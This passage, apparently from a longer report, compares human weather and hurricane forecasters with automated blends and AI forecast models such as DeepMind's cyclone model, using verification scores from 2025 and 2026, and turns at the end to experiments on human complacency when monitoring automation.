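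Forecasters often expect to do best in extreme weather. When predicting three inches of rain in a day, they clearly beat the European model on day 1 in both 2011 and 2012, and the GFS in 2012, but again only matched the ensemble. By day 3 they had no significant lead over any of the better models, and in some earlier years a model had beaten them.

A forecaster can beat a single model by correcting its biases, averaging it with other models, using newer observations or understanding the weather better. The ensemble corrects and averages automatically, and forecasters lose their lead when compared with it, which suggests that most of the lead came from correcting and averaging. But forecasters who are only as accurate as the model can still improve a forecast that combines the two. Stern's *Combining Human and Computer Generated Forecasts Using a Knowledge Based System* reports a 2005 trial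 in Melbourne in which a mechanical combination of official and computer forecasts explained 43.20% of the variation in the weather, against 36.03% for the official forecasts alone.

The temperature results are less favourable to the forecasters. They beat the model output statistics, even when they issued their forecasts four hours earlier, so newer information can't explain their lead. But they prepared their forecast by choosing weights for models and ensembles that software had already corrected for bias, then editing the result. In 2012, they would apparently have done better on days 5 to 7 if they had given all the weight to the European ensemble, which was among the guidance they could use, and edited nothing.

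When forecasters changed a temperature by more than 8°F (4.4°C) from the model output statistics, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15% on average. Small changes, which were much more common, reduced it by about 5%. Novak and colleagues present this as evidence that forecasters can recognise when the guidance is badly wrong. They also say that the comparison needs repeating against better guidance, since the model output statistics were not the most accurate available.

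They warned against generalising from two kinds of forecast and two years of data on the strongest automated forecasts. Comparable automatic corrections did not yet exist for wind, cloud, visibility and some other forecasts. Even so, they found it "difficult to envision the human forecaster adding quality in terms of forecast accuracy" as models and corrections improved.

### How an average can reward the wrong changes

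Brooks argued in *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting* that average error is a poor measure of what a forecaster contributes. In the 1993 data he used, statistically corrected temperature forecasts for the United States were within 5°F of the actual temperature 85% of the time and within 10°F more than 98% of the time. A forecaster who issues a high and a low every day makes 730 temperature forecasts a year. Brooks estimated that perhaps 14 of these offer a chance to make a big difference.

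He imagined two forecasters with partly perfect knowledge. Forecaster A knows when the computer's forecast will be exactly right and leaves it alone. On every other day, A moves it by 1°F in the right direction. Forecaster B leaves the forecast alone whenever it will be within 10°F of the actual temperature, and issues exactly the right temperature on the remaining days. By the usual measure, the square root of the average squared error, A improves on the computer by 17.4% and B by only 11.1%. But hardly anyone would notice A's changes, while B removes all the worst errors.

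A scores better because there are so many small errors. In an invented set of 100 forecasts, 98 are wrong by 4°F and two by 12°F, which gives a typical error of 4.3°F. Improving every forecast by one degree lowers it to 3.4°F, a gain of 22%. Fully correcting the two bad forecasts lowers it to only 4.0°F, a gain of 8%. With the plain average of the errors, which Novak and colleagues used for temperature, the gains are 24% and 6%. The gap is wider because a plain average doesn't give large errors the extra weight that squaring does.

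Brooks makes an exception for temperatures near freezing, where a degree can matter. A fruit grower might be very glad to have forecaster A. Real forecasters also sometimes adjust a figure slightly in the wrong direction, so the example shows a weakness of the score but is little evidence of how well forecasters perform.

He suggested measuring first how well forecasters pick out the days when they can help, and then how well they do on those days. The result for changes of more than 8°F covers part of the second step. It includes only days when forecasters made a large change, so it misses any large errors they failed to notice.

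Many forecasters shared his complaint. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, a 2006 article by Stuart, Market and colleagues, including Brooks, describes a forum in Seattle that as many as 200 people attended. Participants generally agreed that average temperature and rain scores probably hid the forecaster's contribution, and that difficult and high-impact forecasts should be scored separately.

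### A Canadian forecaster against a crude rule

Purcell and Carlsen, two meteorologists in Winnipeg, report an experiment on forecasts for three to five days ahead. In 2001 their office left these forecasts entirely to a computer system called SCRIBE, mainly because of workload. Meteorologists complained that they could do better. The office offered to score any changes they suggested, but nobody formally took up the offer for more than three years.

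In the autumn of 2004, Dave Carlsen, who had the office's best scores that year, agreed to revise the forecasts for five cities over ten weeks. He studied several models and averaged the forecasts from a range of sources. If the average was close to SCRIBE's forecast, he usually left SCRIBE's alone. If the two differed by more than a set amount, such as three degrees for temperature, he looked further and decided whether to change SCRIBE's forecast.

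The experiment also had an automatic competitor, a crude rule nicknamed the "Very Idiotic but Potentially Embarrassing Routine". It always forecast more cloud than SCRIBE did, so it never forecast a fully sunny day. If the forecast high was less than nine degrees above the low, it raised the high. For a while it also adjusted the chance of rain.

| Element | Carlsen's changes | Share that helped | Effect on SCRIBE's error | Effect of the crude rule |
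|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 310 | 82% | −57% | −54% |
| Daily highs | 83 | 77% | −6% for all temperatures | −18% for all temperatures |
| Overnight lows | 19 | 42% | (included above) | (no changes made) |
| Rain and snow | 75 | 36% | +7% | +1% |
| All, including wind | 495 | 72% | −4% | −9% |

Carlsen's changes helped far more often than they hurt, but the crude rule reduced the total error by more than twice as much. Both reduced error mostly by correcting SCRIBE's known biases, and the rule did so more often. It made 748 changes, of which 76% helped. For rain and snow, which the public ranked as the most important part of a forecast in a 2002 survey, only 27 of Carlsen's 75 changes improved the forecast. Purcell and Carlsen add that giving rain more weight in the total would quickly cancel most of the gain from cloud, which the public ranked last.

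The test covered only one forecaster in one season, and the season was unusual because SCRIBE was at its worst in the autumn. The office could also adjust the crude rule during the test, though not retroactively. The result is still good evidence that software can correct a persistent bias at least as well as a person can. The evidence is weaker for unusual weather, where Carlsen had to rely more on meteorology, but he did badly there too. Purcell and Carlsen found that forecasts of uncommon events had an unacceptably high error rate whatever the method.

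### Mass and Bosart on routine forecasts

In 2003 the American meteorologists Clifford Mass and Lance Bosart published opposing views on how much forecasting to leave to machines. Mass, of the University of Washington, criticised the National Weather Service's new practice of having every office edit its forecast maps by hand. Mass (2018) repeated the case with more evidence in *Reforming the National Weather Service, Part 1*. He cited the service's own charts, which showed that an automatic blend matched or beat its forecasters on temperature up to a week ahead and beat them on rain in 12-hour periods.

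Mass had other objections to hand editing. It produces a single forecast, while an ensemble contains dozens, and nobody has time to edit them all. Neighbouring offices make different edits, so the forecast can change abruptly at the boundary between them. Forecasters also sometimes spent up to four hours refining their maps, according to MetEd's training course *Introduction to the NWS National Blend of Global Models*. Mass wanted them to use that time to forecast the next few hours, help local agencies with decisions and prepare for dangerous weather. He wanted them to change the automatic forecast only on the rare occasions when it was failing.

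Mass also pointed out that several private companies, which had removed people from nearly all their forecasts, scored better than the Weather Service in Denver, Seattle and Washington. But he credited the companies' success to better statistical processing and said they could use any model they liked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Weather Service's edits.

According to Novak and colleagues, Bosart worried that forecasters might lose the ability to recognise when to depart from the guidance as more of their work became automatic. Those decisions can matter a great deal, for instance when a forecaster has to judge whether a snowstorm will hit a city.

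Both men wanted a person to step in when the guidance failed badly, but they disagreed about whether forecasters could still do that without regular practice on ordinary days. Average scores support Mass's position on ordinary days, but they can't show whether forecasters need that practice. Leonard Snellman had warned in 1977 that forecasters would come to follow guidance blindly, and Stern answered that forecasts had continued to improve. But better models would make official forecasts more accurate even if forecasters were losing their skill.

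As a compromise, Novak and colleagues suggest that forecasters start from the best available guidance and change it only when they are confident. In their experience, this was a key reason the centre's lead over the European rain model nearly doubled in five years. This approach keeps forecasters involved every day but gives them less practice at producing a forecast themselves.

### The National Blend of Models

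The National Weather Service has since moved a long way towards Mass's position. It developed the National Blend of Models partly because forecasts from different offices did not match. MetEd cites a 2013 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, which found that such inconsistencies could make the service's forecasts less useful. The Blend was meant to give all offices a common starting point.

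*An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026) explains how the software combines forecasts from different models. For elements such as temperature, the software tracks each model's errors over roughly the past 60 to 120 days, corrects the new forecast for them and gives more weight to models that have recently done well. It calculates the weights separately for each element and each forecast hour. For other elements, such as visibility and the chance of rain, there is no reliable map of what happened, so forecasters and researchers choose fixed weights. Manikin and Rudack call these choices "very subjective". Human judgement therefore still affects these forecasts, but people exercise it once for many forecasts at a time.

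By April 2026, the official forecast map for days 4 to 7 in the contiguous United States was the Blend with only minor edits, which the Weather Prediction Center made in consultation with local offices. For days 0 to 3, local offices started from the Blend and made their own edits, but the service planned to pursue a national process for those days too. NWSEO, the employees' union, describes an agreement that makes the Blend the starting point for days 0 to 7 and preserves each office's right to edit.

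The scores for these edits depend partly on what counts as the true temperature. Huntemann, Plumb and Ruth (2017) compared the Blend with the official forecasts from July to October 2016. At 1,319 weather stations, the two were about equally accurate for temperature. On the full map, the Blend appeared better only when scored against the analysis that developers had used to correct it. The official forecasts did equally well against both standards. The station comparison is fairer, and it suggests that the edits made little difference on average, though some may have helped while others did harm. However, the comparison used version 2.0 of the Blend, and the Weather Service now uses version 5.0.

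Like a forecaster, the Blend can score well on average and still do badly on some days. Sims, Young and colleagues (2020) report in *National Blend of Models Update and Performance during High-Impact Events* that it does well over long periods but may not be the best guidance for an individual high-impact event. Manikin and Rudack write that when the first heat wave of the year arrives, the software is still correcting for errors that the models made in late winter and spring, and it can push an already hot forecast higher. In another case, the Blend forecast more than six inches of rain over sizeable areas while giving every location less than a 50% chance of exceeding five inches.

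Version 5.0 removed many contradictions of the second kind by deriving most single figures from the same calculation as the probabilities. Temperature problems remained. In July 2026, the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-70* (2026) announced a fix for abnormal temperature values, especially between seasons and near coasts and the Great Lakes. Among other changes, the software now gives older days less weight when it calculates the correction. A forecaster may be able to spot this kind of error, because the cause is known and the figure may look odd beside those from the individual models. But a fault in a common starting point can affect many offices on the same day, and each has to notice and correct it.

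### Adding AI weather models

NOAA introduced its own global AI weather models in December 2025. WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026) describes one system that combines 31 forecasts from an AI ensemble with 31 from a physics-based ensemble to better represent the uncertainty. Version 5.0 of the Blend, in use since 5 May 2026, includes AI forecasts from both NOAA and the European centre, according to NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026). Forecasters who edit the Blend are therefore editing a forecast partly produced by AI. Measuring what they add now would require scoring their edits against this version on the same days, with separate results for large changes and unusual weather.

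Forecasters may be able to make useful edits when record-breaking weather is possible. Mother Jones' *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in *Science Advances* which found that AI models underperform on record-breaking events. They tend to predict weather closer to what was in their training data. Physics-based models don't have this problem, so if they predict record heat while the AI models predict an ordinary hot day, a forecaster has a specific reason to trust the physics-based models. This is a more promising reason to override a forecast than a general sense that it looks wrong, though the forecaster still has to judge whether the physics-based models are right this time.

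## Hurricane forecasts: specialists weighing competing models in 2025 and 2026

Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center compare competing models and write the official forecast themselves, whereas forecasters who edit the National Blend of Models start from one automatic forecast. After each season the Center scores both the models and the official forecasts. In 2025 an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted the paths of storms more accurately than the specialists did at most lead times, and by September 2026 it was doing so again.

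### One six-hour forecast cycle

While a storm is active, the Center issues a forecast every six hours. It predicts the position of the storm's centre and its strongest sustained wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Each forecast starts from the state of the storm at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 or 18:00 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time) and comes out three hours later.

In the noon cycle, the specialist has until 15:00. The GFS, the main US global model, also begins a run from noon conditions, but it finishes at about 16:00, an hour too late. The Center calls such models *late*, and nearly all the large physics-based models are. According to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the Center therefore uses software to smooth the 06:00 run and shift it so that its predicted noon position matches where the storm was at noon. If the run put the storm 20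 nautical miles (37 km) too far east, the software moves the predicted track that distance west, and what the run predicted for 18 hours ahead becomes the forecast for 12 hours ahead. The software also adjusts the storm's predicted strength. A run can be up to 12 hours old. Specialists receive the European centre's main physics-based model only from midnight and noon runs, so in the noon cycle they use a shifted run from midnight.

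The shift corrects the starting point but does little else. If the old run predicted that the storm would pass around the wrong side of an area of high pressure, the shifted run does too. The specialist has six to twelve hours of satellite images and aircraft measurements that the run didn't use, much as the rain forecasters had newer observations than their models.

The shifted runs usually disagree, and consensus aids combine them. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists the members of each aid. TVCA is a plain average of Atlantic track forecasts from up to six models, and it needs at least two. The eastern Pacific version is TVCE. HCCA has up to 12 components, weights them by past performance and applies corrections for their biases. In a hypothetical case, three models forecast that a storm will be 0, 30 and 90 miles west of a port in three days. The plain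 average is 40 miles west. If the third model usually places storms 30 miles too far west and is the least accurate, a corrected consensus might change its forecast to 60 miles, then weight the three models at 40%, 40% and 20%. The result would be 24 miles west.

The specialist then chooses a track and wind speeds. They can adopt an aid's forecast, lean towards one model, or stay close to the forecast from six hours earlier. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that specialists judge which models best capture a given storm and blend them. They also study live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's structure. For this choice, the computer is somewhere between levels 2 and 4 on the ten-level scale, and the specialist is in the loop.

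### The 2025 track scores

After the season, the Center reconstructs each storm's path and strength from all the data it has. It calls the result the *best track* and measures how far each forecast position was from it. To allow for easy and difficult years, it also works out *skill*, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

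The baseline for track forecasts is a statistical model that uses the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 48-hour forecasts missed by an average of 53.4 nautical miles and the baseline by 190.6, a skill of 72%.

When the Center compares the official forecast with models, it counts only the cases that all of them forecast, so the official averages in these comparisons differ a little from the full-season averages. DeepMind's entry is the mean of an ensemble of 50 forecasts.

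| Average track error, 2025 (nautical miles) | Official forecast | DeepMind | HCCA | TVCA or TVCE | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 135 |
| Atlantic, 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 139.6 | 78 |
| Atlantic, 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 189.7 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 48 hours | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 116 |
| Eastern Pacific, 96 hours | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 | 91.4 | 66 |
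| Eastern Pacific, 120 hours | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 128.3 | 49 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's lead over the specialists in the Atlantic as slight. That fits the 12-hour forecasts, where their errors differed by less than a mile, but DeepMind's error was 16% smaller at 48 hours and 18% smaller at 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, it was 27% smaller at 96 hours. Even so, the specialists' Atlantic track errors were below the five-year average at every lead time, and their eastern Pacific errors were the lowest on record from 24 to 120 hours.

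They also beat HCCA in five of the six rows, whereas the rain forecasters only tied with the best automatic combination. But in 2025 the specialists could consult DeepMind's model, which the consensus aids did not yet include. From 12 to 96 hours in the Atlantic, the official error fell between HCCA's and DeepMind's, as one would expect if specialists had started near the consensus and moved part of the way towards DeepMind's forecast, though averages can't prove that they did. Over 2023–25, most of it before the model arrived, the official Atlantic track forecasts had about the same skill as the best consensus aids.

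### Wind strength and rapid intensification

The specialists did better on intensity, the storm's maximum wind speed. In the Atlantic they had the smallest error at 12 and 96 hours. DeepMind's error was slightly smaller than theirs from 36 to 60 hours (12.3 knots compared with 13.1 at 48 hours). In the eastern Pacific the official forecast beat DeepMind at every lead time and was about as accurate as the best consensus aids.

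*Rapid intensification* means that a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. It is dangerous because a place preparing for a tropical storm may have a day or less to prepare for a major hurricane. The Center scores these forecasts with the critical success index, which is another name for the threat score used for rain. In 2023–25 the official forecasts scored higher than the models in both ocean basins and caught a larger share of the cases. In the Atlantic, they also had smaller wind errors at almost every lead time when a storm was rapidly intensifying or any forecast predicted that it would. In the eastern Pacific, some aids and regional models did better beyond 36 hours, although there were few cases. These results are some of the best evidence that forecasters add accuracy in unusual weather. However, most of those three seasons came before DeepMind's model, so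 they are weak evidence of how specialists would do against it.

Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, was the best example of the specialists' success. The winds steering the storm were weak, the models disagreed widely, and nobody knew how fast it would develop. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm, the Center predicted a 125-knot hurricane over western Jamaica. The track forecast it issued four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles. The Center also gave nearly three days' notice that Melissa would make landfall as a Category 5 hurricane, the highest class. Melissa came ashore with winds of 160 knots and killed 45 people in Jamaica.

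Through 96 hours, the official forecasts of Melissa's intensity had smaller errors than every model and aid. DeepMind's track forecast was as good as the official one or slightly better, and much better than any other individual model's. Wallace Hogsett of the Center told the National Weather Service that the AI models settled on the likely track and intensity very early. The specialists had the AI models to look at, and nobody recorded what they would have forecast without them.

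The Center's forecasts for other storms were worse. It made large intensity errors for Humberto as it strengthened rapidly, and for Jerry, which failed to strengthen as predicted. In the Pacific, the Center underestimated how much Erick would intensify before hitting southern Mexico.

Imelda was hard to forecast in September 2025 because the models' long-range tracks fell into two groups and nearby Humberto could affect the storm's path. A plain average of two groups of tracks can lie in the gap between them, where no model predicts the storm will go. Early official forecasts brought Imelda closer to the US coast than it came. The Center also sent an aircraft around both storms in one mission, for the first time, to get more observations into the models. That decision may have improved every forecast that followed, though it would not appear in a table of overrides.

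### The claim that the official forecast beats every model

In the same interview, Hogsett advised the public to focus on the official forecast, saying that verification over many storms shows it "surpassing any individual model forecast." The National Hurricane Center similarly states on its page about models, updated in June 2026, that official forecasts have smaller errors on average than any individual model.

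The claim fits the 2024 season, when the official track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time and beat the individual models in almost all cases, according to PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?* (2025). It doesn't fit the 2025 track scores, in which DeepMind was ahead from 12 to 96 hours in the Atlantic and from 36 to 120 hours in the eastern Pacific. The Center had published those scores two months before it updated the page.

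Read charitably, the claim covers several years, or track and intensity together, and no individual model has a long record of beating the specialists at both. But someone who read only the page would conclude that the official track had been the most accurate available, and in 2025 it usually wasn't. Better reasons to rely on the official forecast are that it comes with warnings about wind and storm surge, it is steadier than the models, and someone has checked it against the latest observations.

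### Whether specialists should defer to the best model

The specialists had to choose a model before the 2025 season, so they could not use the final scores to decide whether to simply publish DeepMind's tracks. Those scores show that doing so in the eastern Pacific would have cut the average 96-hour error by more than a quarter.

PreventionWeb named the European model and the GFS as the best individual track models of 2024. A specialist who deferred to the GFS in the Atlantic in 2025 would have had an average error of 78.9 nautical miles at 48 hours and 362.3 at 120 hours, more than twice the official error. Deferring to the European model would have produced smaller errors, 65.2 and 174.5 nautical miles, but these were still larger than the official forecast's.

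Luck also tends to make the top-ranked model look better than it is. Suppose the nine individual models in the Atlantic comparison were equally good, and chance alone typically moved each one's season average by 5 miles, independently of the others. The best of the nine would then look about 7 miles better than its true average, and people would call it the model to follow. DeepMind's lead over the official forecast at 48 hours was 7.8 miles.

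The number of forecasts makes that lead look more certain than it is. A new forecast comes out every six hours, so if a model misjudges the winds steering a storm, many forecasts in a row can be wrong in the same way. The 135 forecasts at 48 hours come from at most 11 named storms, about 12 forecasts for each. With *n* forecasts in all, *m* for each storm and a correlation of *r* between results for the same storm, the number of unrelated forecasts that would be equally informative is roughly

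n / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

If r is 0.5, the 135 forecasts give about as much information as 20 unrelated ones. Suppose the gap between DeepMind's error and the official error typically varies by 25 miles from case to case. A lead of 7.8 miles would be 3.6 times its standard error (the typical effect of chance on the average) with 135 unrelated forecasts, which would be convincing, but only 1.4 times with 20, which chance could easily produce. The official forecast's lead of 4.6 miles at 120 hours is even less secure, because it rests on 59 forecasts.

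These objections don't account for DeepMind's results. At 48 hours, its Atlantic error was 24 miles smaller than that of the next best individual model. If nine models were equally good, the best of them would be unlikely to lead by that much through chance. DeepMind's model also led in two ocean basins with different storms. It is fairer to choose a model on its 2025 record and then test it in 2026, and DeepMind's has done well in 2026 so far.

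Even the best model shouldn't automatically get all the weight. Under the weighting rule for two forecasts, giving HCCA some weight would have improved DeepMind's 48-hour Atlantic tracks unless the correlation between their errors was above about 0.79. That figure is the smaller error divided by the larger, and it is approximate because the rule uses squared errors. A specialist who trusts DeepMind most can therefore still be right to move its track a little towards the others.

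### The 2026 season

James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compared track errors up to 6 September 2026 across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind again had the most accurate tracks of any publicly available guidance, and beat the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the most accurate.

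In August, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced that the model could give an extra day of warning and that the company was making it open source. The Straits Times explains that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The 2025 Atlantic scores are consistent with this, since DeepMind's error at 72 hours (66.5 nautical miles) was close to the European model's at 48 (65.2). The gain over the specialists was smaller, at about nine hours, because the official forecast was about as accurate at 63 hours as DeepMind's was at 72. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's 96-hour forecasts had a lead of about 20 hours by the same calculation.

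The 2026 results come mostly from the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts 10 named storms in the Atlantic, of which only one, Isaias, became a hurricane. WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026) reports that this was the fewest hurricanes in an Atlantic season since 1925, and that a measure combining the storms' strength and duration was about 16% of average. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes, according to WSB Radio's *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014* (2026). DeepMind's lead in 2026 is therefore good evidence about the Pacific, where it had also done best in 2025, but thin evidence about the Atlantic. Franklin's comparison also ends a month before Isaias. The Center published its 2025 verification at the end of March 2026, so its full scores for 2026 will probably appear in spring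 2027.

Isaias was the season's only test of the models on an Atlantic hurricane. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore in the Panhandle, near Destin, on 9 October. A specialist who had averaged the two groups of models would have predicted landfall too far west. On intensity, however, the Center's blended forecast was better than DeepMind's. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, says that it blends the best models because each storm is difficult to forecast in different ways. One storm isn't conclusive, but the same split between track and intensity appears in both seasons' scores. This suggests that the useful decision is which model to trust for each part of the forecast.

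By June 2026 the Center had added DeepMind's model to TVCA, TVCE and the plain average for intensity, and by October it listed the model in HCCA as well. This should make the aids more accurate and harder for specialists to beat. When all six members of TVCA are available, DeepMind's track already counts for a sixth of the average, so a specialist who starts from TVCA and then leans towards DeepMind gives the model extra weight. That may be sensible for a model this accurate, but it should be deliberate. If the 2026 scores show that HCCA with DeepMind included beat the official forecast on track, specialists will find it harder to argue that their adjustments improve accuracy.

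### Accuracy and run-to-run consistency

Forecasts also have to be steady enough to act on, so the forecast for a given moment should change little from one issue to the next (run-to-run consistency). Brown says individual models can "wildly flip" their tracks or intensities between cycles. Specialists change the official forecast more gradually, and wait to see whether a shift in the models lasts before fully adopting it.

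The Center compared the accuracy and consistency of Atlantic track forecasts made four and five days ahead in 2023–25. The official forecast was more accurate and notably more consistent than the GFS, the European and British models and HCCA. It was about as accurate as TVCA and more consistent. Results in the eastern Pacific were similar, except that the plain average there was as accurate as the official forecast or slightly more accurate. The comparison did not include DeepMind's model.

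Hurricane Lowell showed in September 2026 that the forecast with the smallest average error over a storm's whole life may not be judged the best for the days when people have to prepare. Lowell, which peaked as a Category 5 hurricane according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau. Over the three days before its closest approach, the expected track moved a long way east, suddenly putting both islands at risk of a direct hit. Up to 8 September, DeepMind had much smaller track errors for Lowell than any competitor, including the official forecast. But its successive forecasts jumped about before they settled on the eastward trend, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had homed in on the track faster and with more consistent timing.

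Evacuation planners care about this because their decisions are expensive and slow to reverse. In an invented example, a county orders an evacuation when the forecast puts a hurricane's centre within 50 miles of it. The storm eventually hits the county, so each distance in the table is also the forecast's error.

| Hours before landfall | Model's predicted distance | Decision | Official predicted distance | Decision |
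|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 10 miles | Evacuate | 55 miles | Wait |
| 66 | 75 miles | Cancel | 48 miles | Evacuate |
| 60 | 5 miles | Evacuate | 42 miles | Continue |
| 54 | 70 miles | Cancel | 35 miles | Continue |

The model's average error is 40 miles, compared with 45 for the official forecast, but only the official forecast gets people to evacuate. A planner who followed every change in the model's forecast would have reversed the evacuation decision three times, and residents might have ignored the next order. A sensible planner who knew the forecast tended to jump would wait for it to settle, but may not have enough time.

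Adjusting the forecast gradually makes it less accurate when the change in the models is real. Suppose specialists always move the forecast halfway from its previous position to the model's latest one. If the model's jumps around the true track are random and unrelated, this rule cuts their typical size by about 42%, making the forecast steadier and more accurate. But if new observations show that the storm really will pass 80 miles further east, the official forecast is 40 miles short at the next issue, 20 at the one after, and 10 at the third. Anyone who knew the rule could also predict the next correction, so the forecasters had information they weren't using. Local 10's Michael Lowry, who used to advise the Center, writes that it knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency.

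Software could also apply the halfway rule, so steadiness alone is as weak a reason to use a human forecaster as correcting a persistent bias was in Winnipeg. Specialists add something if they can tell a real shift from a temporary one, for instance by checking the newest aircraft data or whether different kinds of models have moved together. The 2023–25 comparison is encouraging because the official forecast was steadier than TVCA in the Atlantic with no apparent loss of accuracy. However, that comparison doesn't include a smoothed version of TVCA, which would be the proper benchmark. Steadiness could reduce accuracy more for DeepMind's tracks, because more of that model's jumps may be worth following.

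### Record-breaking weather

Specialists may also need to judge between models when a storm or heat wave goes beyond anything in the training data. The earlier warning about AI models and records comes from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, who published *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* in *Science Advances* in April 2026. They used data for 1979–2017 to find the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind for each map square on land in each calendar month. They then looked for cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. For 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring squares in the same event.

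One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the European centre's high-resolution physics-based model. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all days, but the physics-based model was more accurate on record-breaking cases at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors were larger the further a record exceeded the old one, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

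Choosing cases by their outcome can favour a model that predicts extremes too often, because it leaves out false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored false alarms and ran a test on cases that the models had forecast as records. The physics-based model still performed better. The AI models also tended to be wrong on the same events, so adding a second or third AI model to a consensus aid may help little in the cases where a physics-based one could help most. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds in parallel.

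Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in October 2026 with *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They argue that the April study compared different kinds of forecast. Its AI models were trained to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. If the old record is 40 °C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, such a model predicts 39 °C, which is below the record, although there is a 50% chance of breaking it. A single run of a physics-based model follows one possible outcome and will sometimes predict 42 °C. They argue that the fair comparison is between ensembles.

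They compared two AI ensembles, one of them DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, with the European physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better on the probability of record heat. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to about the same level, but its probabilities remained less accurate than those of the AI models. The AI models' lead was smaller when the forecasts were checked against weather stations, and inconsistent when they were checked against the reanalysis that Zhang and colleagues had used.

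The reply removes much of the reason to prefer a physics-based model whenever record heat is possible, at least where forecasters have a good AI ensemble. The April result still applies to single AI forecasts of the kind tested. Neither paper settles which kind of model to prefer for hurricanes. Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, and say it is still unknown whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones beyond the historical record. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with unprecedented events, because they learn from the same historical data, and Physics World reports that the team is now testing them. The AI models' results for Melissa, one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record, are encouraging but cover only one storm.

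Forecasters have other reasons to keep physics-based models. The AI models in both studies start from initial conditions that a physics-based system helped to produce, and they were trained on reconstructions made with one. An AI model that predicts tracks well can also be useless for intensity. The European centre's AI model did well on hurricane tracks in 2025, but it made storms so weak that its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple climatological baseline. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction to the single forecast that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms, but the correction does not yet apply to the ensemble. Until it does, a specialist can still use the ensemble for tracks while disregarding its wind forecasts.

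## Experiments on how well people watch automation

Every six hours, a hurricane specialist who chooses the official track has to work out where the storm is going. If software chose the track and the specialist only monitored it, they would have to notice the software's mistakes without being prompted. Psychologists have few chances to measure how well people do this during real storms, so they have used simulators, where they can make the automation fail on purpose and record who notices.

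### Complacency on a busy screen

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people flew a simple simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the software missed.

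For some participants, the software caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose software varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this *complacency*, which here means checking a machine too little because it seems to be working well.

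When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability was constant. So they were able to see the failures, but stopped looking often enough when they had two other tasks. The software's predictability seems to have mattered as well as its record, because the constant-reliability group included people whose software was consistently poor.

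It is hard to say whether those participants did anything wrong. If a forecaster needs three minutes to check one town's temperature properly, and one temperature in 100 is badly wrong, finding one error takes five hours of checking on average. With a thunderstorm approaching, the forecaster may be right to leave the temperatures alone, although anyone who later looked only at the missed error would probably call that complacency.

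Alberdi et al. (2009) object to terms such as "over-reliance" for a similar reason. Such terms suggest that the person's attitude is at fault, and organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. Training would do little for the forecaster with the thunderstorm. A second forecaster on the shift, or a list of the ten most doubtful towns, would help more.

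### Errors of omission and commission

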